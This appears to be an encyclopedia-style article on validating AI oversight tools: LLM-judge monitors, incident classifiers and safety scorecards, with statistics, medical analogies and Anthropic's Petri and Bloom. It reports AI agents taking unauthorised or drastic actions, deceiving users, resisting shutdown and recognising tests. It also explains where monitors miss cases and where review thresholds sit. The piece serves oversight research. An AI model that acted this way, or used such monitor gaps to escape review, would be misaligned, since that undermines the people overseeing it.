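# Independent validation of AI oversight and governance tools

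## The tools and the terms needed to judge them

Oversight and governance tools for artificial intelligence (AI) are fixed procedures, run by software or people, that assign labels or scores to what AI systems do or to the conditions under which organisations build and deploy them. Some check the record of an AI system's work and mark the steps that nobody authorised. Others sort news reports of AI accidents into categories or grade companies on their safety practices. Validation means checking whether these labels and scores are right. Its vocabulary comes largely from medical testing, where a test can miss an illness or report one the patient doesn't have, and from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety or ability.

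### Tools that label AI behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Its transcript is the log of those actions. Developers collect far more transcripts than their staff can read, so they usually review them with an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade or label outputs.

In April 2026 OpenAI described a simple example in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model. The company took the openings of real internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 Thinking each continue them in a simulated environment, and passed the last turn to a monitor. The monitor assigned a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. It rated 0.01% of each model's turns severity 3 and none severity 4. In OpenAI's routine monitoring, staff mainly review transcripts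 rated 3 or 4, so one that deserves a 3 but receives a 2 will usually go unread. The company is building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

Such labels also serve as evidence about a whole model. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and about 2.1% from a near-final gpt-5-thinking, and the company took the drop as support for its training against deception. Other judges have narrower uses. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, uses one for four separate checks, and Anthropic's open-source auditing tools Petri and Bloom both use a judge to score transcripts as the final step.

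*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) says that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance, among other things, depend on scores for AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that such testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

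### Tools that label governance conditions

An incident classifier assigns each report of harm involving AI to a category. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that starts from a precisely worded question. A language model reads entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on news reports. It selects the entries that match the question and estimates how many harms each one covers. Because the news misses most harms, the analyst adds estimates from other sources of both total harm and exposure (the number of people or conversations at risk). The trends in harm and exposure together determine the label: Escalating, Mitigating, Concentrating, Receding or Unclassifiable.

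Their main case concerns US users who sought support from chatbots over suicide or self-harm. The estimated number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure rose faster, from 4 million conversations to 12 million. The case was labelled Mitigating, with a weight of 58.6% after the analysts allowed for uncertainty. The Escalating label comes with advice to respond urgently and possibly regulate, while the Mitigating label comes with advice to continue monitoring, so a classifier error can lead to a government getting the wrong advice.

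Company scorecards are a tool of the same kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) and Mistral last with an F (0.33). The individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the seven agreed.

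Policy coding applies a similar procedure to texts. A coder reads a law or company document and records whether it contains a given provision. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does much the same for what developers disclose.

The likely users of these tools cannot check the labels themselves. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals, who mentioned government research, advocacy and updates to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as possible uses. Of 44 questionnaire respondents, 95% said they would use other people's results if the method was sound.

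### Codebooks and reference standards

A coder is any person or system that assigns labels under written rules. Those rules are the codebook, which defines each label and gives instructions for doubtful cases. A dispute in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what their users have allowed, shows why the codebook matters. A user asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The agent sent the dates together with the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator labelled this as beyond the user's authorisation. The LLM judge did not, because the task described the forbidden act as a full export of the user's account, with unreleased recordings, guest lists and venue access codes. Both coders had the facts right, but they had no rule on whether a venue counts as part of "the dates", and a more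 capable judge would have had the same problem.

To test a tool, evaluators compare its labels with a reference standard, which is a set of labels they treat as correct. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the reference standard is the majority vote of three annotators on 200 instances of agent behaviour. Measured against that vote, LLM judges did well on checks such as whether the agent had damaged the environment. They did worse on whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. Researchers often call such labels "ground truth", but "reference standard" is a safer term because the majority of annotators can be wrong.

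### One monitor in numbers

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts. According to the reference standard, 200 of them contain an unauthorised action. A monitor catches 160 of these and wrongly flags 196 others.

| | Unauthorised action | No unauthorised action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 160 | 196 | 356 |
| Monitor does not flag | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

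Prevalence is the share of all items that are true cases (200 / 10,000, or 2%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags (160 / 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (9,604 / 9,800, or 98%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases (160 / 356, or 45%). Sensitivity and specificity each use counts from one column of the table, while precision uses the top row, which includes counts from both columns.

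The precision figure matters to a reviewer who works through the monitor's flags, because more than half of them are false alarms. Someone worried about missed unauthorised actions needs the sensitivity figure, because the monitor did not flag 40 of them, or one in five.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the tool labels correctly, is the number most readily quoted in reports. Here it is (160 + 9,604) / 10,000, or 97.6%. A program that flags nothing would miss every unauthorised action, but its accuracy would be 98% because it would label all 9,800 ordinary transcripts correctly.

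Published tests can have the same problem. Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how organisations make amends after AI incidents, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to label reparative actions in 1,060 incidents. On a check sample of 200, with 20 incidents for each category of action, the model's labels were 87% accurate when compared with human labels. If that figure counts every present-or-absent decision, and a typical category applies to about a tenth of the sample, then answering "absent" every time would score around 90%. Sensitivity and specificity for each category are needed because overall accuracy alone can't show whether the model can identify the actions.

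Precision has a different weakness because it changes with prevalence even when the tool stays the same. If half of 10,000 test transcripts contained an unauthorised action, the invented monitor, still with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would flag 4,000 true cases and 100 others, for a precision of 98%. Real violations can be much rarer than 2%. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 5 violations in 10,000. At that rate, the monitor would catch 4 cases and raise about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 2%.

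A precision figure is hard to interpret without the prevalence in the dataset used to measure it. For the GPT-5 deception monitor, OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but did not report how many were deceptive. If half were, the two figures would imply that the monitor flagged nearly 20% of the honest conversations. In production it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking responses. Either the dataset had a much smaller share of deceptive conversations, or its honest conversations were harder to distinguish from deceptive ones than those in production are. Either way, the precision in production may not be 81%.

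Sensitivity depends on which cases go into the test, though it does not vary mechanically with prevalence in this way. The GPT-5.5 monitor was given ten attempts at each of 21 real severity-3 transcripts, and it rated them severity 3 or higher in 97.6% of attempts. On another 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as borderline severity 3, the figure was 69%. A single overall figure would have depended on how many borderline cases the testers included.

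### Reliability and validity

Every figure in the table is calculated on the assumption that the reference standard is correct. If the people who set it were mistaken about what counts as an unauthorised action, the calculations would not reveal the mistake. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements give the same result, such as those of the same judge on two days or of two coders on the same transcripts. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, measure reliability. Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users say it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, separates random from systematic error. Random error makes coders disagree, but agreement statistics cannot detect a systematic error that all the coders share.

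*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a scoring error in a system where several language-model agents work together. The judge was meant to count hallucinations, defined as falsehoods that an agent asserts, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that warned the others about a teammate's wrong date had to repeat the date, so the judge counted the warning as a hallucination. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring, so adding judges would have produced agreement without correcting the error. The mistakes were also unevenly spread across the conditions being compared, so a set-up that led agents to report one another's errors more often could look more prone to hallucination.

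Human coders can share a habit too. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a machine-learning engineer at Meta sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes without seeing the author's labels and matched the author on all 20. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations. Both coders classified these by their consequence, legal liability, rather than by their mechanism, hallucination. Yet both classified a borderline error by a Waymo vehicle by its cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats this distinction as the main one among incident taxonomies, separating those that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify the harm it did. *Evaluation Blindness* presents the perfect match as strong evidence that experts can apply its classes consistently. That is fair enough for 20 items, but an engineer who used the counts to decide what to repair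 would find the two hallucinations counted as legal problems.

Some tools report agreement between models as part of their output. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with incident records. It had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope", and used unanimity as a signal of confidence. Unanimous labels may well be more accurate on average, but language models learn from overlapping text, so three of them can misread an incident in the same way.

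Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether LLM judges change their verdicts when they should. They edited the graded texts in two ways. The first kind of edit left the quality being judged intact, so a good judge should keep its verdict. The second changed that quality slightly, so a good judge should respond. Judges that were steady under the first kind of edit scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness. Steadiness alone does not show that a judge is good, because a judge that always returned the same verdict would be perfectly steady.

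Psychometrics divides validity further. Content validity is whether a tool covers everything it is meant to measure. A monitor that checks only for deleted files has little content validity if agents can also send unauthorised emails. Criterion validity is whether the tool's labels correspond to an outside measure or outcome, such as security breaches that investigators later confirm. Construct validity is whether the tool measures the intended property rather than something that tends to accompany it.

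That last distinction is a particular problem for scorecards. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers have difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose. Four of the nine companies did not return its survey, and the only three companies with a failing overall grade were among those four.

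## What makes a validation external and independent

Two tests of the same tool can produce very different figures, depending on the data and on who runs the test. An external validation tests a finished tool on data that was not used to build it and that came from another source, setting or period. In an independent validation, the testers did not build the tool and gain nothing from its success. A company that tries its own monitor on another firm's transcripts has run an external test that is not independent. If an outside laboratory reruns the monitor on the company's original transcripts, the test is independent but not external.

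### What can be new in a test

Suppose the makers of the invented monitor built it in spring, using transcripts from their company's coding agents. A later test can differ from that original work in five ways. The data are new if the monitor runs on transcripts that its makers never used. The labels are new if other readers, or readers with a different codebook, decide which transcripts contain an unauthorised action. The people are new if someone else chooses the transcripts, runs the monitor and calculates the results. The period is new if the test is run in autumn, after the company has changed the model behind its agents. The setting is new if the agents now answer customers' emails instead of writing code.

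Testing a monitor on new transcripts, new labels or a new kind of task can each expose a different fault. A monitor that relies on quirks of the transcripts used to develop it will do worse on new ones, even from the same agents. A monitor whose results depend on one team's reading of "unauthorised" will score lower when another team relabels the same transcripts. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands may be excellent on coding work but useless on emails.

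The usual names for tests fit these five dimensions roughly as follows, where "old" means the same as in development.

| | Data | Labels | People | Period | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | New items, old source | Old rules | Old | Old | Old |
| External validation | New | Usually made afresh | Old or new | Often new | Often new |
| Replication | Old or new | Old rules | Usually new | Usually new | Close to the old one |
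| Audit | Often old | Old, sometimes rechecked | New | Old or new | Old |

A replication repeats a study to see whether the result recurs, so the team follows the original rules closely. An audit inspects how people built and used a tool, and the auditors may not collect any new transcripts.

Writers use these names loosely. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* warns that hospitals commonly adopt automated sepsis alarms "without internal validation". The phrase seems to mean a hospital's own test of a product it bought. Such a test would have new data, new people and a new setting, so the table would class it as external. A validation can also be new in one element but not in others. OpenAI's forecast of how often a model would misbehave after release covered a new period but did not involve new people. It is safer to check each of the five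 elements than to rely on the name.

### The argument for independence

The case for having people other than its builders validate a tool rests on three premises: builders make many choices that they don't write down, they gain if the tool does well, and these choices can move the result in the tool's favour. If all three hold, builders' figures will tend to be too high, and readers won't know by how much.

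This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The invented monitor missed 40 of the 200 transcripts with an unauthorised action. Suppose the user's instructions were vague in 30 of those 40, and the builders drop those 30 from the test because nobody can say for certain what the user had allowed. This decision is defensible, and it raises sensitivity from 80% to 94% (160 / 170). The 160 cases that the monitor caught probably include some vague ones too. Dropping those as well would lower the figure again, but builders have less reason to look for problems in cases the monitor got right.

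An outsider also has to decide what to do with vague transcripts, but should have no reason to prefer the decision that helps the monitor.

### Violence risk assessment

Psychiatry offers a direct test because both designers and outsiders have studied the same kind of tool. Clinicians and prison staff use structured instruments to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to be violent, and the scores can affect whether someone goes free. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) gathered studies of nine common instruments, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people, and compared studies with a designer of the instrument as an author to studies without one.

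Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the instrument flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A ratio of 1 means that the instrument is useless. Designers' studies averaged 6.22 and independent studies 3.08. An instrument that wrongly flags 30% of the people who never offend would catch 73% of those who do if its ratio were 6.22, but 57% if its ratio were 3.08.

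The second premise is easy to confirm here. Designers sell manuals and scoring sheets, run training sessions, appear as expert witnesses and attract research funding. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies in which a designer or translator of the instrument was an author. None disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although several journals required authors to disclose such conflicts.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and they did not cover the same instruments as the independent samples. A fifth of all samples tested the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, whose designers meant it to measure personality, not to predict violence. All of those samples came from independent teams, which may have lowered the independent average for reasons unrelated to authorship. Designers' samples were also more likely to count only violent offences as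 the outcome (75%, against 42% of independent samples). The review's regressions controlled for the type of offence but not for the instrument. The effect was also unclear when the researchers counted only people rated high risk as flagged.

An innocent explanation is also possible, because designers may train their raters better and use the instrument as they intended. If so, their figures show how well it performs when experts use it, and the independent figures show how well it will perform in an ordinary clinic. We can't tell from the published record whether this is the reason, since only 37 of the 104 samples came with a report that the raters had any training in the instrument.

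Earlier reviews disagreed about whether there is an authorship effect. One found it for three instruments, with average correlations between score and outcome of 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in the others. Two found none, but designers of two of the reviewed instruments wrote one of these, and designers of well-known instruments supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues criticise both on statistical grounds. Part of the evidence about authorship effects therefore comes from people with a stake in the answer. On balance the evidence supports the argument for independence, but it would be wrong to treat the twofold gap as the amount by which designers exaggerate.

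### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes patient-record software, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when Wong and colleagues published an external validation of it in 2021. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that the study was done in Michigan.

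*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a model that was less accurate than previously reported, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5.

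The hospital, the patients and the researchers all changed at once, so the drop could come from any of them and is not clear evidence of another authorship effect. Later comparisons suggest that the place and the method matter a great deal. The first version of the model used the same fixed formula everywhere, yet *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

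The same paper notes that testers must choose how to evaluate the model's scores, because it keeps producing new ones while a patient is in hospital. They can take each patient's highest score and check whether that patient ever developed sepsis, or they can treat every score as a separate prediction. The two methods measure different things and can give different figures for the same model. So the first premise applies to outside testers too, and one independent validation may be a poor guide to how the model will perform at the next hospital.

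Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These figures are not directly comparable with the lower ones for the first version, because they come from a different kind of test. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version is trained on each hospital's own records. A test at such a hospital can use new patients and a new period, but not a new setting. Precision was still low, staff still faced a heavy load of alerts, and results varied widely between institutions. The study recommends that every hospital adopting the model run its own validation.

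The labels can also change, because doctors define sepsis in several ways. Epic trained the second version of its model on one definition, an international consensus known as Sepsis-3. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests the model against more than one definition, which shows how much its apparent accuracy depends on what counts as a case.

### A definition from banking

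American bank regulators had a working definition of independence for fifteen years. It came from their 2011 guidance on the statistical models banks use for purposes such as scoring borrowers, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Validators were supposed to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Independence therefore depended on a person's job and incentives, and a bank could use its own employees instead of an outside organisation.

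Regulators rescinded the guidance on 17 April 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same text, which it summarises in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, including checks of a model's reasoning and comparisons of its results with what happened. But it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

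The regulators also left out generative and agentic AI because they consider both too new and fast-changing, and they plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them. A bank that uses an LLM judge to check its AI agents therefore can't cite either document as a standard the judge has met. The 2011 wording is still a useful question to ask anyone who validates such a tool, but it has no official force.

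### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic's auditing tools Petri and Bloom are a good modern example because the company has described in detail how it built and checked them. Petri starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation that a researcher wants to test. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it and wants support for destructive plans.

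A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It plays the user, writes the background instructions for the model under test (the target), and makes up tools and the results they return. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, picks out relevant passages, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. Researchers use the scores to find the transcripts most worth reading.

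Bloom tests a single behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the software generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and has a judge score each transcript. Its main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

A score from either tool depends on the auditor and the judge as well as the target. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini drew out far more bad behaviour than the other auditors did with an early version of the auditor's instructions, but that advantage disappeared after Anthropic revised them. As a judge, o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and rated worrying transcripts too leniently, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for its own Claude Opus 4.1.

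The argument for independence is about choices like those revisions. Anthropic's staff ran Petri, read the weak transcripts, changed the instructions and ran it again. They also found that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned contrary to the scoring rules, apparently because of something else in it. So the staff added extra dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", where judges could record such things. Anthropic calls its evidence that this helped anecdotal. The company deserves credit for saying so, but readers still can't see which alternatives it tried or how they would have changed the results.

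Anthropic also stood to gain from the results. In the 2025 pilot, which compared 14 models on 111 seeds, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 performed best, and according to the technical report they "roughly tie" on most dimensions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named Sonnet 4.5 the lowest-risk model on the overall misalignment score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. It also called the evaluation "very provisional" and noted that Sonnet 4.5's outputs often raised the possibility that it was being tested, which made comparison harder.

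To reduce bias, Anthropic used five models from three companies, each as both auditor and judge, and averaged the results of all 25 pairings. This limits the influence of any one judge, including one that favours models from its own company. But it can't correct a bias in the seeds, the dimension definitions or the judge's instructions, because Anthropic wrote them and all 25 pairings shared them.

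### How the makers checked the judges

For Petri, Anthropic measured the reliability of judges, meaning how closely they agreed with one another and with themselves. In preliminary experiments, two scores from the same judge for the same transcript typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The technical report does not compare the judge's scores with human labels, and it tells users to review a sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the judge. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly says that researchers need to check an automated grader's reliability on their specific task.

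In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared their judge's scores with human ones. During development they repeatedly adjusted the judge after reading transcripts it had scored badly. After settling on a final version, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had a range of models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

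The result is encouraging, and it was right to finish the judge before labelling the test transcripts. But the sample was small. With only 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.93, by the usual approximation. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the check can't show whether the judge is good at recognising any particular one. Gupta and colleagues also picked transcripts from across the range of scores. The correlation would probably be lower in a batch of mostly middling transcripts, because clear-cut cases at both ends are easy to put in order.

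The 0.86 correlation also applies to only one judge model, so someone who runs Bloom with a GPT-5 judge can't rely on it. Anthropic reported correlations for the other judges of 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for o4-mini. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Claude models did best partly because the team had used those models' mistakes to refine the instructions.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a tool that counts scores of 7 or more will report the right number of cases. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many could rank them almost perfectly and still report far too many cases. Gupta and colleagues looked at this by sorting scores into low, medium and high. They found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most often in the low and high groups, and they could find no common cause for the few large disagreements.

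On the five dimensions, this was an internal validation with new labels. The transcripts came from Bloom's own simulated scenarios, and the team that built the judge also supplied the human scores. The correlation therefore could not reveal a mistake that the team and its judge shared.

Gupta and colleagues ran a second check that depends less on their own labels. They instructed a Claude model to display a quirk, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects, and hid the instructions from the judge. For nine of the ten quirks tested, Bloom gave the altered model higher scores than the ordinary one. Because the researchers planted the quirks themselves, no one had to read the transcripts to establish the right answer. The weakness is that a quirk planted by instruction may be more obvious than one a model picks up in training.

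Bloom could not separate the two models on the tenth quirk, self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much, so there was no difference to find. They may well be right, but they looked for an explanation after seeing an unwelcome result and settled on one in which the tool was not at fault. An outside team could have read the same transcripts and confirmed or challenged that explanation.

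### What the move to Meridian Labs changed

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company gave up direct control over a tool it uses to assess its own models.

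Meridian Labs now maintains Petri, and in future versions it can rewrite the seeds, redefine the dimensions or replace the judge's instructions without asking a company whose models Petri ranks. The current version is still based on Anthropic's work, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* acknowledges, and the examples in its documentation use Claude models as both auditor and judge.

The handover did not validate Petri's judge. Anthropic's announcement lists three main improvements in the accompanying version, Petri 3.0, but none is a new comparison with human labels. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now generates the scenarios and passes them to Petri's auditor and judge. The 0.86 correlation is therefore less relevant, because it came from Bloom's earlier judge and cannot be assumed to apply to Petri's. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5,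 and in doing so it is still testing its own product, regardless of who maintains the software.

Petri 3.0 changed the test setting through an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that Dish runs the target model inside real software for coding agents, with that software's own instructions and tools, which the auditor previously had to invent. This is meant to make it harder for the model to notice that it is being tested.

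An earlier update shows why scores need to be checked again in a new setting. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewritten seeds and a filter that rejected implausible messages from the auditor. With both in place, the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of a test fell by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave because the new seeds hid them better. Anyone looking only at the scores could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

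### Replies to the argument

Outsiders often can't validate a tool, partly because they may not get the data. Singh and colleagues requested figures missing from 164 published studies and received them for 52. A company's agent transcripts are even harder to share because they can contain private code and customers' messages. Open tools such as Petri remove part of the problem, because anyone can run them on publicly available models. UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

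Outsiders may also get the set-up wrong. Anthropic was an outsider when it tested other companies' models. It accessed two of them, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, through an intermediary service, and both often failed to write tool commands in the required format, which made their results hard to interpret. When Anthropic used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an auditor, the model mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts. A tester who missed such faults would blame the model or the tool for problems caused by the set-up.

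These are good reasons to involve the builders, and they can be involved without evaluating their own work. A builder can supply the data, explain the settings and look for technical faults before anyone sees the results. The outside team can still choose the test cases, obtain the labels and decide what to publish.

Outsiders have interests too. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client. Non-profits also need money. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that several evaluation bodies use, have appealed for funding on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. Researchers can also gain from finding fault. Ivanov praises Petri's realism measures for reducing how often models output statements that they are in a test, but adds that another method of checking gives less favourable results. His criticism may be correct,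 but he has also published a competing approach and so has an interest in making it.

Readers can judge a validation's independence by finding out who paid for it, who chose the testers, and whether the builder could have stopped the testers from publishing a bad result. Requiring testers to have no interests at all would rule out almost every test, but it helps if outside testers' interests differ from the builder's, because a favourable result from a critic is harder to explain away than one from the team that made the tool.

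## Where the correct labels come from

An outside team that tests the invented monitor must first determine which of the 10,000 transcripts contain an unauthorised action. Because true cases are rare, even a low error rate in this reference standard can distort the monitor's score. Suppose the team's readers mark all 200 true cases correctly but also wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 ordinary transcripts, which is 98. The reference standard would then have 298 cases. A perfect monitor would flag only the 200 real ones, so the team would report a sensitivity of 67% instead of 100%.

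The correct labels can come from people who read the transcripts, testers who planted the behaviour, or later events such as a confirmed security breach.

### Human judgment

Having one expert label everything is the cheapest option. The expert may know things that the codebook leaves out, such as which commands are routine at the company. But nobody can tell from one person's labels which are mistakes and which reflect the expert's own reading of "unauthorised".

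A consensus standard comes from several coders who either vote, as in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, or discuss each case until they agree. Voting removes many accidental mistakes. If three coders each mislabel 10% of transcripts, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. Discussion can work better than voting when one coder has noticed a line that the others missed, but it can work worse when the others defer to the most confident coder.

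In adjudication, two coders label everything separately and a third person decides the cases where they differ. With the same 10% error rate, the two would disagree on 18% of transcripts, so the adjudicator has much less to read. They would agree on the wrong label for another 1%, and even a perfect adjudicator can't correct those transcripts because the adjudicator never sees them.

All these figures hold only if coders make mistakes independently, so they don't apply when coders share a misreading. Human judgment can establish how informed people apply a rule to a transcript, but not facts missing from the transcript, such as a manager's spoken permission to delete a file.

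### Standards that change during grading

Coders also change their minds about the rule as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a prototype that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. In the task they supplied, the model extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their marks.

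The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Several people went back to change earlier grades, while another twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous ones.

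This was a small study from 2024, with sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common drift is among trained coders with a written codebook. But it shows how drift can spoil a reference standard. If a coder starts strict and relaxes halfway through, the early and late labels follow different rules, and a tool's score will depend partly on the order of the transcripts. The proper-noun case has a further problem, because the participants relaxed the rule in response to the outputs they were grading. This moved the standard towards what the model already did, which raises the model's score without any improvement in its outputs.

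Some drift happens because coders learn as they grade. One participant who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules that were not in the task's instructions. Coders can use this by grading a practice batch, then revising and finalizing the codebook before they label the test transcripts. If they have to change a rule later, they should relabel everything under the new one.

### Items with more than one defensible label

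Even with a fixed codebook, there can be items to which a rater could reasonably give more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Evaluators usually hide the problem by making each rater pick a single label and combining the picks into one "gold" label per item.

Suppose ten coders read two transcripts from the invented monitor's test. On transcript A, seven think only "authorised" is defensible and three think only "unauthorised" is. On transcript B, all ten think either label is defensible, and seven happen to choose "authorised". The vote is 7 to 3 both times. An LLM judge that labels B "unauthorised" loses a point, although every coder would have accepted its answer.

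These lost points don't cancel out if people and models tend to choose differently when more than one label is reasonable. Coders who lean towards the lenient label will seem to disagree with a judge that leans towards the strict one, even if both accept the same labels as reasonable. A judge that is worse at applying the rule could then score higher because it leans the same way as the coders.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual method with one that asks raters for every label they consider reasonable (a "response set"). Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. This matters because many validations are done to choose a judge.

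Adding raters can't fully fix the problems caused by making each rater choose a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* includes a proof that, even if raters make no errors, nobody can recover their response sets (all the answers they consider reasonable) from single choices unless the instructions fully specify the task. Clearer instructions also save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. In simulations, one rating per item under full instructions was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item under incomplete instructions.

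A company can use lists of acceptable labels even if its monitor must either flag a transcript or leave it alone. It can set a threshold, for example by counting a transcript as a case when at least half the coders include "unauthorised" in their response sets. Outsiders can then see and dispute the company's decision about how cautious to be, which each coder would make privately in a forced choice.

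### Planted truth

Researchers can avoid arguing over labels by creating the cases themselves, as the Bloom team did with its quirks. They can also insert an unauthorised action into a transcript or train a model to misbehave. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers do this because the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown and other possible causes are hard to control. Researchers call a model with planted behaviour a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

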